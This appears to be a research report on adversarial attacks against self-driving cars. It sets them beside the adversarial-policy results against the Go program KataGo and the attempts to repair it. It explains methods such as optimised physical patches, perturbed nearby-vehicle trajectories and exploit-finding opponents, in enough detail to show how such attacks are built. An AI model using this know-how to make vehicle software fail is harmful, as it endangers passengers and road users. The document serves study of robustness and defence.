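# Adversarial vulnerabilities in self-driving cars and what the Go results say about them

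## How a driving system works and what an adversarial input is

In a self-driving car, sensors, software and controls do some or all of the driving. Together they form its driving system, whether or not a human supervises them. Much of the software consists of neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from large amounts of example data instead of following rules written by an engineer. These networks can do very well on ordinary inputs and still fail on adversarial ones. An adversarial input is anything an attacker puts in front of a car's sensors, or does near the car, to make its driving system fail, such as a sticker on a road sign, a picture on the back of a van, or a car that swerves in a particular way.

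In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained weak opponents that reliably beat superhuman programs at the board game Go, and warned that similar failures in autonomous vehicles could be disastrous. A Go program receives the exact position on the board and chooses one move, whereas a car's software has to work out its situation from imperfect sensors and act on it many times a second.

### From the sensors to the brakes

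A car travelling at 50 km/h on a city street covers about 14 metres a second, so if a pedestrian steps out between two parked vans 40 metres ahead, the car will reach them in less than three seconds. In the classic design, called a modular system, separate programs handle the stages between the first image of the pedestrian and the brakes, and each program passes its result to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces this chain from sensing to control.

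A driving system first senses its surroundings, using some combination of cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras supply detailed images in which software can pick out lane markings, signs and people. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it works in bad weather but gives a coarser picture. Manufacturers combine these sensors very differently. According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), recent Teslas carry 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar, while the current cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carry 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars.

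A detection program then finds the pedestrian in the data, draws a box around the figure, and attaches a label and a position. If the car has several kinds of sensor, the system must also combine their data, and the stage at which it does so affects security. Gupta and Passerone note that when a system merges raw data or partly processed features, a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the combined data. A system that processes each sensor's data separately can compare the results, though it may lose some of the benefit of analyzing all the data together.

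Tracking links the boxes from successive moments into one pedestrian walking left at a certain speed. Prediction extends that movement several seconds ahead and places the pedestrian in the car's lane. Planning chooses a path and speed that stop the car before that point. Control turns the plan into commands for the throttle, the steering and, in this case, the brakes.

The planner in such a chain works from a list of objects, not from the images. If the detector misses a pedestrian, even a flawless planner can plan a path through the place where the pedestrian is standing. Engineers call this error propagation. It lets an attacker target different stages of the chain, for example by using a printed pattern to disrupt detection, or by driving oddly nearby to disrupt prediction while detection still works.

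An end-to-end model replaces the chain, or most of it, with one trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path or to controls. Developers train the whole network together on the final driving behaviour, so training uses errors in the path to adjust the earliest layers as well as the last ones. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. They describe a common two-step training method in which the network first imitates human drivers, then improves through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes in rare and dangerous situations, many of them synthetic. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that many such models output waypoints, a series of positions for the car to pass through, which a conventional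 controller converts into steering and acceleration. In the street example, the model takes in an image and outputs a path that stops short of the pedestrian, without necessarily producing the statement "pedestrian, 40 metres" at any step in between.

The label "end-to-end" covers a variety of designs, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it overloaded. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says the term describes how a system is trained, not the shape of its network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three components in the company's own system: an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data; a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, for unusual scenes; and a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates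 the car's path. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, presents the same three. Waymo trains them jointly, but the system still produces explicit objects, and a separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) uses the term "modular end-to-end" for jointly trained networks that keep intermediate results such as these objects.

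A single network has no object list for an attacker to corrupt, but this also leaves engineers without one to inspect. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *AD²* that the parts of an end-to-end system communicate through learned features with no plain meaning, which makes it hard to trace a disturbance from the camera to the wheels.

### Driver assistance and driverless service

Whether a software mistake becomes a crash depends partly on whether a person is there to catch it. The standard scale, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from level 0 to level 5. *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a level 2 system as one that steers, accelerates and brakes continuously while the driver remains fully responsible and has to watch the road. At level 4, the system drives within a limited service area and nobody inside needs to be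 able to take over. In this report, "driver assistance" means level 2 and below, and "driverless service" means level 4, which in practice is mostly robotaxis. NHTSA lists level 3, where the car drives but may ask the human to take over, as not widely available to buy, and levels 4 and 5 as not for sale to consumers.

The boundary between driver assistance and automated driving has become harder to notice from the driver's seat. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe supervised systems, often labelled "L2++", that can drive a whole city journey while the driver only monitors. Legally, these systems are still driver assistance. An attack on such a car has to cause an error that the driver does not correct in time, whereas a robotaxi has only its own checks to catch the error.

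### The formula behind an attack

Suppose a trained network with internal settings, or weights, $\theta$ receives an input $x$, say a camera image, for which the right answer is $y$. Its loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and training consists of adjusting $\theta$ to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and looks for a change $\delta$ to the input that drives the loss up:

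$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$S$ is the permitted set, which contains the changes the attacker may make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this expression the common basis for attacks and defences. The permitted set has to be narrow enough that $y$ remains the correct answer. Without a limit, an attacker could swap a photograph of a stop sign for one of a tree, and the correct answer would become "tree".

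An attacker who knows the weights can compute, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker raises the loss. The attacker changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into $S$ if it has left it, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues found that this procedure, projected gradient descent, reached similar losses from many random starting points, which suggests that it usually gets close to the worst input this kind of search can find.

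An input that produces a high loss may not cause a crash. The network may misclassify a sign that the car would have ignored anyway, whereas a slight sideways error in a planned path may matter far more. Attacks on driving systems therefore often replace the general loss with a measure closer to the car's behaviour, such as how far a predicted path shifts to the left.

### What the attacker may change

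For images, the usual permitted set lets every pixel change by at most a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an $\varepsilon$ of 8 lets each one move by about 3 percent of that range, which a person will hardly notice. This limit is mathematically convenient but fits physical attacks poorly, because someone at the roadside cannot normally edit the image between the camera and the computer.

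A patch, a printed or displayed pattern that an attacker optimises to mislead a vision model, comes with a different limit. The pattern may look like anything at all, provided it stays within a small area. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, searched for one pattern $p$ that would work in many scenes at once:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

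Here $A$ pastes the patch into image $x$ at location $l$ after a rotation or change of size $t$, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. Averaging over scenes, places and transformations (the $\mathbb{E}$) lets the pattern work outside the computer. In the demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. The patch also had some effect on a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

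An attacker can also use another car's movement as the input. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked the prediction stage by altering the recent path of a nearby vehicle. They kept its speed, its acceleration and the rate of change of its acceleration within three standard deviations of the average in real traffic data, and moved no point of the path by more than one metre. They chose one metre because lanes in their data are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7, which leaves a car in the middle of its lane one metre on each side. A real driver could therefore follow any of the permitted paths without leaving the lane. In one example, the other car drives straight on, but the prediction program forecasts a lane change and the car under attack brakes to make room.

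Attacks of this kind typically alter only the part of the path that the victim has already observed, according to *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025). The Go opponents, by contrast, were adversarial policies. An adversarial policy is a way of acting, usually learned, that responds to what the victim does and makes it fail without touching its software. The equivalent on the road is a driver or computer-controlled car that adjusts its behaviour as the victim reacts.

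### Threat models and access

Any claim that a system is vulnerable depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, controls and wants. Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical access, such as altering objects beside the road, from remote access to signals and from privileged access to the car's stored data or software. An attacker needs at most physical or remote access to use adversarial inputs. These inputs act on a model that is already trained, unlike poisoning, which corrupts the training data. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls attacks through a trained model's inputs evasion attacks.

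The attacker's knowledge falls into three grades:

- With white-box access the attacker has the model's weights and can run the search above directly.
- With gray-box access the attacker can only query a copy, feeding it inputs, reading the outputs and keeping what works.
- With black-box access the attacker has neither the weights nor a copy to query, builds the attack against a different model, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack made for one system to work on another.

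Papers define "black-box" and "graybox" attacks differently, which can change what a result means. NIST counts an attacker who sends queries as black-box, while Sun and colleagues use "graybox" for an attacker who may have the model's weights. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) also distinguishes knowledge of one model from knowledge of the whole car. Sahu and colleagues are the strictest and allow no queries.

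Which grade of access is realistic depends on the target. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) regard black-box transfer as the most practical assumption for the sign-recognition systems in production cars, since manufacturers keep the software closed and no general method exists for extracting it. But anyone can buy such a car and drive it past test patterns, which is a slow way of querying a copy of the system. Attackers can't do this with robotaxis, which are not for sale. White-box tests remain useful even where no attacker could get the weights. As NIST explains, researchers run them to find out how a system holds up against the worst adversary.

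### What counts as failure

Attacks on perception mostly take two forms. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. A hiding attack generally has to keep working as the car approaches, because one clear detection in time may be enough for the car to stop, while an appearing attack may need to work only for a moment.

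Researchers usually report a model's average performance over a set of typical situations. Mądry and colleagues gave a formula for an alternative measure, which takes the loss on the worst permitted input for each situation and averages those losses. The two measures can differ greatly. When Zhang and colleagues searched their set of ordinary-looking car movements for the worst cases, the prediction models' error rose by about 150 percent.

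A blind spot is a class of situations that a system misjudges badly even though it performs well in general. If these situations very rarely occur by chance, they barely affect average-case performance and may do little harm without an attacker. But when an attacker can create them at will, their natural rarity doesn't matter, and the relevant measure is worst-case performance.

The simplest way to test a driving model is to feed it recorded images and count its wrong answers. But when a car is driving, what it does now changes what its sensors pick up next. A closed-loop test reproduces this, on a track or in a simulator. Sahu and colleagues, for instance, used the CARLA driving simulator at 20 steps a second, with each command moving the car before the next image arrived. This feedback can make an error worse, since a small drift puts the car at an angle that was rare in its training data,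 and then it drifts further. It can also help the car recover, because the car gets another look at a sign a moment later. Counting wrong answers on recorded images cannot show which of these will happen.

The score in that simulator is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one stop sign scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 48. None of the five penalties covers a needless emergency stop that causes no collision, so behaviour that would be dangerous on a motorway can go unpenalised.

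Five kinds of dangerous action matter most:

- Failing to stop: the car drives through a stop sign at a crossroads while another car is crossing.
- Braking without cause: on a motorway the car brakes hard for a vehicle that is not in fact moving into its lane, and the driver behind runs into it.
- Leaving the lane: on a two-lane country road the car drifts over the centre line towards oncoming traffic.
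- Driving at the wrong speed: the software takes a 25 mph sign outside a school for a 45 mph one, and the car speeds up.
- Taking a wrong route: a robotaxi goes straight on where it should have turned left, and carries a passenger who does not know the city somewhere an attacker chose.

The last of these need involve no crash and no traffic offence. Sun and colleagues built their attack around it for that reason.

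Researchers have looked for such failures by attacking game programs, analysing in theory which features of the Go result also apply to cars, and adding hostile road users to simulated traffic. They have also shown printed and projected patterns to driving software in laboratories and to production cars on test tracks. Crash and incident reports record what has happened on public roads, and other experiments measure how well defences work against attackers who know about them.

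## Game experiments: how weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

### The rules of Go and the program KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, normally 19 lines by 19. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes its stones off the board. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins, after White receives extra points for moving second (6.5 in the experiments below).

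Human players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them if play continued, and removing those stones before counting. Programs need an automatic rule. Under the rule in these experiments, almost every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no enemy stone.

The attacks mainly targeted KataGo, a program by David Wu that in 2022 was the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible next move a probability, in effect a quick guess at what a strong player would choose. The value head estimates the chance of winning from that position.

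KataGo improves on these guesses with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Go programmers call each addition a visit. To decide where to look next, the search starts from the current position and repeatedly steps from a position $x$ to whichever following position $c$ has the highest score:

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\,\hat{\pi}(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

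Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average of the value estimates for $c$ and everything the search has examined beyond it, $\hat{\pi}(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move leading to $c$, $S$ is the number of positions examined so far from a given point onward, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves with high value estimates so far. The right-hand term is a bonus for moves that the policy head gives a high probability but the search has barely examined. An unexamined move with a probability of 1 percent gets the same bonus as a move with a probability of 50 percent after 49 visits. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the mirror image of this rule to look for the reply that is worst for KataGo. The more visits a move receives, the more likely KataGo is to play it.

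KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play. Its policy head learns to match the results of the search, and its value head learns to predict who won. Better heads improve the search, which then produces better training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero made this approach famous, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reported a version that needed about 50 times less computation than comparable methods.

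Self-play might be expected to remove weaknesses, since each copy gains by finding the other's mistakes. In an idealised form, it provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to attack. They estimated that its latest network played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with about 128 visits per move or more.

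### Training an opponent against a frozen victim

The attacker in this study can only place stones and pass, as in ordinary Go, but it has gray-box access to KataGo's network. The victim is frozen, so it does not learn from its losses.

Wang and colleagues adapted AlphaZero-style training to produce an adversary that could beat KataGo. Among other changes, they replaced self-play with victim-play, in which the adversary plays against KataGo. They trained the adversary's network only on its own turns, because training on KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

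Wang and colleagues also changed the search. Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent looks for the best reply, so it drops any plan that a good reply would refute. The adversarial version draws the opponent's replies from KataGo's own policy head and averages value estimates only over positions where the adversary is to move or the game is over. The search can therefore keep a plan that any competent player would refute, if KataGo is unlikely to find the refutation. This form treats KataGo as if it played without looking ahead. An exact form runs KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits in that search, so Wang and colleagues used the faster form for training.

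The adversary's network started from random weights, partly because the attacker had no access to KataGo's weights and partly to encourage it to explore unusual play. An untrained network loses every game against a superhuman program and so learns very little about how to win. The fourth change, a curriculum, solved this. For the stronger of their two attacks, Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against an early KataGo network without search, then moved it to the next stage whenever its win rate passed 50 percent, later 75 percent. The last of the 28 stages used the latest network with 131,072 visits of search per move. This curriculum was possible because KataGo's developers had published the whole training history.

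An adversary could beat KataGo by being a stronger Go player, which would not reveal a blind spot. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to humans whom KataGo beats. They also compared how much computation the adversary and KataGo needed.

### The passing exploit

Training the earlier of the two attacks took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 processor, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo's latest network. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games when that network played without search.

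The adversary encloses one corner of the board and leaves the rest to KataGo, apart from some stray stones inside KataGo's area that human players would regard as dead. The adversary then passes, KataGo passes too, and the game ends. Because of the stray stones, KataGo's large empty areas touch both colours and count for neither player, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After KataGo's last move, the value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent in every game. KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points on average when it was one move from losing by about 86.

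*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some members of the Go community doubted the exploit was real, since KataGo would have won under human scoring. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under the computer rules more than under any other set, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play. KataGo did lose the game it was configured to play. The exploit is narrow, though. The victim in the headline result played at a professional level, not a superhuman one, and a little look-ahead was enough to protect it. Using the exact form of the adversarial search, the adversary still won 88 percent of games when KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, but only 8 percent when it used 16.

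Wang and colleagues then stopped the attack with a handwritten rule that barred KataGo from passing while it still had a legal move outside territory that was certainly its own. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, and the patch barely changed KataGo's strength in ordinary play.

### The cyclic exploit

Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it exploited a different weakness. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring, a group that loops round and connects to itself. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere, and fills the ring's last liberties, capturing enough stones to decide the game.

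In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10, and a strong human would also have been far ahead from that position. The adversary set up its bait at move 20, and at about move 74 it began to encircle KataGo's ring of stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that they think even a player with only a few months' experience might find.

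The adversary, searching 600 visits per move throughout, achieved these results:

| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The results at 4,096 visits are the most reliable, because the samples are large and KataGo was already much stronger than any human at that setting. The 72 percent win rate at ten million visits comes from fifty games, which leaves a margin of about 12 points either way. In those games KataGo also ran its search on 1,024 parallel threads, which weakens play somewhat for a given number of visits. But ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so a user could hardly give the program more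 time.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo's latest network. A less trained version, at 7.6 percent of that computation, already won 94 percent of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary played about a million games, compared with 56.6 million for KataGo. The attack therefore takes much less computation than training KataGo, but still a large amount. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that could reduce this amount. MADRID searches for situations that a multi-agent policy handles badly, without training an opponent, and the paper contrasts it with the computationally intensive tree search used in the Go attacks.

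### Confident until the capture

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value head estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swung sharply back and forth before settling on a loss, while the adversary's estimates changed slowly. Monitoring KataGo's confidence would usually have given no useful warning.

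Wu hypothesises that the network computes how safe a group is by passing information along its stones, and that in a ring the information travels round without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They swapped the colour of one stone in positions with a ring, which broke the ring but left the state of the game almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, and the difference showed up strongly in a few channels in layer 26. They do not claim to have found the root cause, which may lie in earlier layers.

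Searching further ahead helps KataGo only somewhat, because the search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, picked ten positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had also trained against victims that searched deeply, and its traps became longer. The gap between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself averaged 6.4 moves in games against the weaker searcher and 8.4 in games at ten million visits. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits. It still picked a losing move in all five.

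Rings like this are rare in ordinary play, which probably explains why the weakness stayed hidden. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. Wu had already corrected some other weaknesses by hand, but he could do so only because they were known. For example, he added an input for "ladders", long forced chases across the board that Go networks tend to misread.

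### Weak against people, strong against programs

The adversaries are poor Go players. One author, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the passing adversary overwhelmingly. Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary on the online server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Its search assumed that its human opponents would play like KataGo, which may have made it lose some games, though Wang and colleagues doubt a better model would have changed much.

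The adversary's wins and losses against KataGo are also lopsided. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a collection of game records from FAR AI, the research group where several of the authors work, includes wins at ten million visits by 89.5 to 167.5 points and losses by 127.5 and 282.5 points. The adversary gives away most of the board to build the ring, so if KataGo saves the ring, the adversary has almost nothing left.

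Wang and colleagues then ran the adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. Among versions of KataGo, the adversary did well against a network from midway through training but poorly against a much earlier and weaker one, which made so many needless defensive moves that some accidentally saved its stones.

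A person using the adversary's method did far better than the transferred program. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the ring without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, which was unaffiliated with the researchers. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. According to TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*, Pelrine said that learning the method is "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult". Pelrine added that a human opponent would easily notice the ring closing.

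Other players have since used the same idea against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The programs apparently share a weakness to rings, though the exact moves that exploit it differ between programs. An attacker could therefore work out the principle by studying a program that is open to inspection, then apply it by hand to a closed one. Wu has since retrained KataGo on ring positions, which made it nearly immune to the original adversary but not to a version trained further against the retrained program.

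### Earlier results with simulated robots and AlphaZero

The idea of an adversarial policy came from experiments with simulated humanoid robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked robots that other researchers had trained through self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Their adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many.

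In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker succeeded in 47 percent of games. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, often without touching the runner, and won 86 percent of games because the runner fell over.

To test whether seeing the blocker caused the runner's falls, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed value. The blinded runner did worse against normal blockers but beat the adversary 99 percent of the time. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of these games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to make the runner lose. The runner failed against a specific set of postures that the adversary had learned in training.

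The attack did not work everywhere. In a sumo-wrestling game, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This was very effective against one victim but did worse than normal opponents against two others. The attack was also much less effective against four-legged robots, whose bodies give an attacker fewer joints to position. These robots were far from superhuman, but the Go experiments showed a similar failure in programs that beat every human.

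Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind had meanwhile been attacking a replica of AlphaZero. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), they trained an opponent that used the victim's own network in its search, to measure exploitability, which is how much a best-possible opponent gains against a fixed agent. According to Wang and colleagues, the opponent in the published version of 2022 won 90 percent of Go games against the replica when the replica played without search, and 65 percent when it searched with 800 visits. Nobody has measured the replica's strength against people, but Wang and colleagues estimated it at anywhere from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman.

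The exploit was more like the passing trick than the ring. After its network predicted a certain win, the victim passed on a nearly full board, and the automatic scoring gave the game to the opponent. Timbers and colleagues suspect that such boards appeared only at the very start of self-play and that the network had since forgotten how to score them.

In chess, the same method beat a version of the victim from early in training (50,000 training batches) but none with 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues attribute this to the opponent's random starting point, since an opponent that never wins gets no signal about what works. Wang and colleagues solved this problem with their curriculum, so the chess result is weak evidence that chess programs are safe. It also provides no evidence that they share Go's weakness.

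### The warning about autonomous vehicles

Wang and colleagues ended their paper by saying that similar failures in safety-critical systems such as automated financial trading or autonomous vehicles "could have dire consequences". In a conference talk on the paper, they explained that in high-stakes uses, including self-driving cars, being superhuman most of the time does not matter if a system can still fail catastrophically. They did not test any driving system, so the warning is an inference from Go.

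They also acknowledged that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they proposed trying the attack on strong systems in other games and settings. But the KataGo result suggests that other systems may be vulnerable too. KataGo trained entirely on games against an opponent trying to win, and it still had a weakness that a trained amateur could exploit at will. There is no obvious reason to expect a system with less practice against hostile opponents to be safer.

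In the earlier humanoid study, Gleave and colleagues argued that a frozen victim is realistic for autonomous vehicles, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it. They also pointed out that pedestrians and other drivers can affect a car's camera images, but only by doing something physically possible, much as a Go player can only make legal moves.

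The researchers chose games in which one side's gain is the other's loss because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative setting. Driving is such a setting, since road users mostly cooperate. A pedestrian who knows that a car will always stop can delay it by repeatedly stepping off the kerb. The car loses time, but each time it stops, it does what a careful driver would do.

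## Game experiments: attempts to repair the Go programs

One handwritten rule stopped the passing exploit. Nobody has found a comparable rule for the ring exploit, so any repair has to change how the program learns or what kind of network it uses. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three such repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Several of them had also worked on the original attack.

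*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* describes Go as a favourable setting for building robust programs. The programs are far stronger than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and a program that improves against its worst opponent need not get worse against others. The two main requirements for a repaired program were that it should not lose through blunders a competent human would avoid, and that training an adversary to beat it should take a great deal of computation. The adversaries again had gray-box access to a frozen victim and searched 600 visits per move.

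### Retraining on ring positions

Wu began retraining KataGo in December 2022. About 0.08 percent of its self-play games started from handwritten positions based on the adversary's strategy, and KataGo played both sides from there. As online players found other troublesome rings, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Wu reported in the discussion under the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* that two months of this training had already changed KataGo's judgement of many ring positions dramatically.

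The attempt to repair KataGo worked well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues ran that adversary against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it won 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo did not search and none of 400 when KataGo used 600 visits. But after they trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had been retrained for a year. Another fine-tuned ring adversary won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. They trained a second adversary from a much earlier starting point to encourage new strategies, and it found an exploit that doesn't involve a ring.

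In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the adversary has arranged the stones so that doing so would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. One of the adversary's dead groups therefore comes back to life. The adversary won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, although KataGo needs only about 64 to be superhuman. Training the adversary took 6 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

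Wu explained the gift in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary of the work. The same shape turns up fairly often in ordinary games, where it is harmless. When Wu changed the repetition rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, so the network had apparently never learned that the rule could matter there. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so extra search helps KataGo more against the gift than against a ring.

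In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new adversaries to the training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 percent to 3 percent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older ring adversary for 293 GPU-days, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train KataGo by then. The adversary learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 56 percent of games against the May network at 65,536 visits.

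### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had retrained KataGo against attacks as people found them. Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They trained the 2022 version of KataGo against the original adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued this way for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength.

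KataGo quickly learned to beat each new adversary more than 95 percent of the time at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100 percent, even against opponents whose overall play was poor. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker. At 4,096 visits each, the final version lost 66 percent of its games to the version it had started from, although it remained clearly superhuman.

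Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary again, this time without training KataGo further in response. The adversary won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Training it, including the original attack, took 26 percent of the computation used to train the defended KataGo. All nine adversaries used rings, which differed mainly in their size, their position and the small group trapped inside. A person who can handle one version can almost certainly handle them all.

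An outside attacker would not have followed KataGo through every round. To imitate one, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against only the final version, starting from an early stage of the original attack. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits with about 5 percent of KataGo's computation, but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. Another, which started from the finished original attack, won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096.

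The collapse at 4,096 visits is the best result for any of the defences, but it may not be permanent. The original ring adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so a stalled training run is weak evidence of what a longer one would find. The ninth-round adversary had already won games against the defended KataGo at high search.

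### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the ring attack probably all used convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone has to cross the board step by step. Wu's theory that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly as information circles a ring closely fits this design. A vision transformer instead divides the board into small squares, and each square can use information from every other square within a single layer.

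Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer Go program from scratch, using only its own self-play games, so it could not have inherited the weakness from KataGo's games. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it played just below the highest human rating on record, and with 65,536 it played above that rating. It also won two of three games against professionals.

Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the 563 used to train the transformer. The transformer had trained for a tiny fraction of KataGo's time, so the experiment cannot show how a transformer with KataGo's resources would do.

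The transformer's defeat shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutions. Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional program in the same way, and the adversary built for the transformer beat it too. The transformer even misjudged a ring they constructed by hand on an 11×11 board, where distance should be less of an obstacle. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer could overcome the weakness. Convolutions may still make it somewhat worse, since the small convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer.

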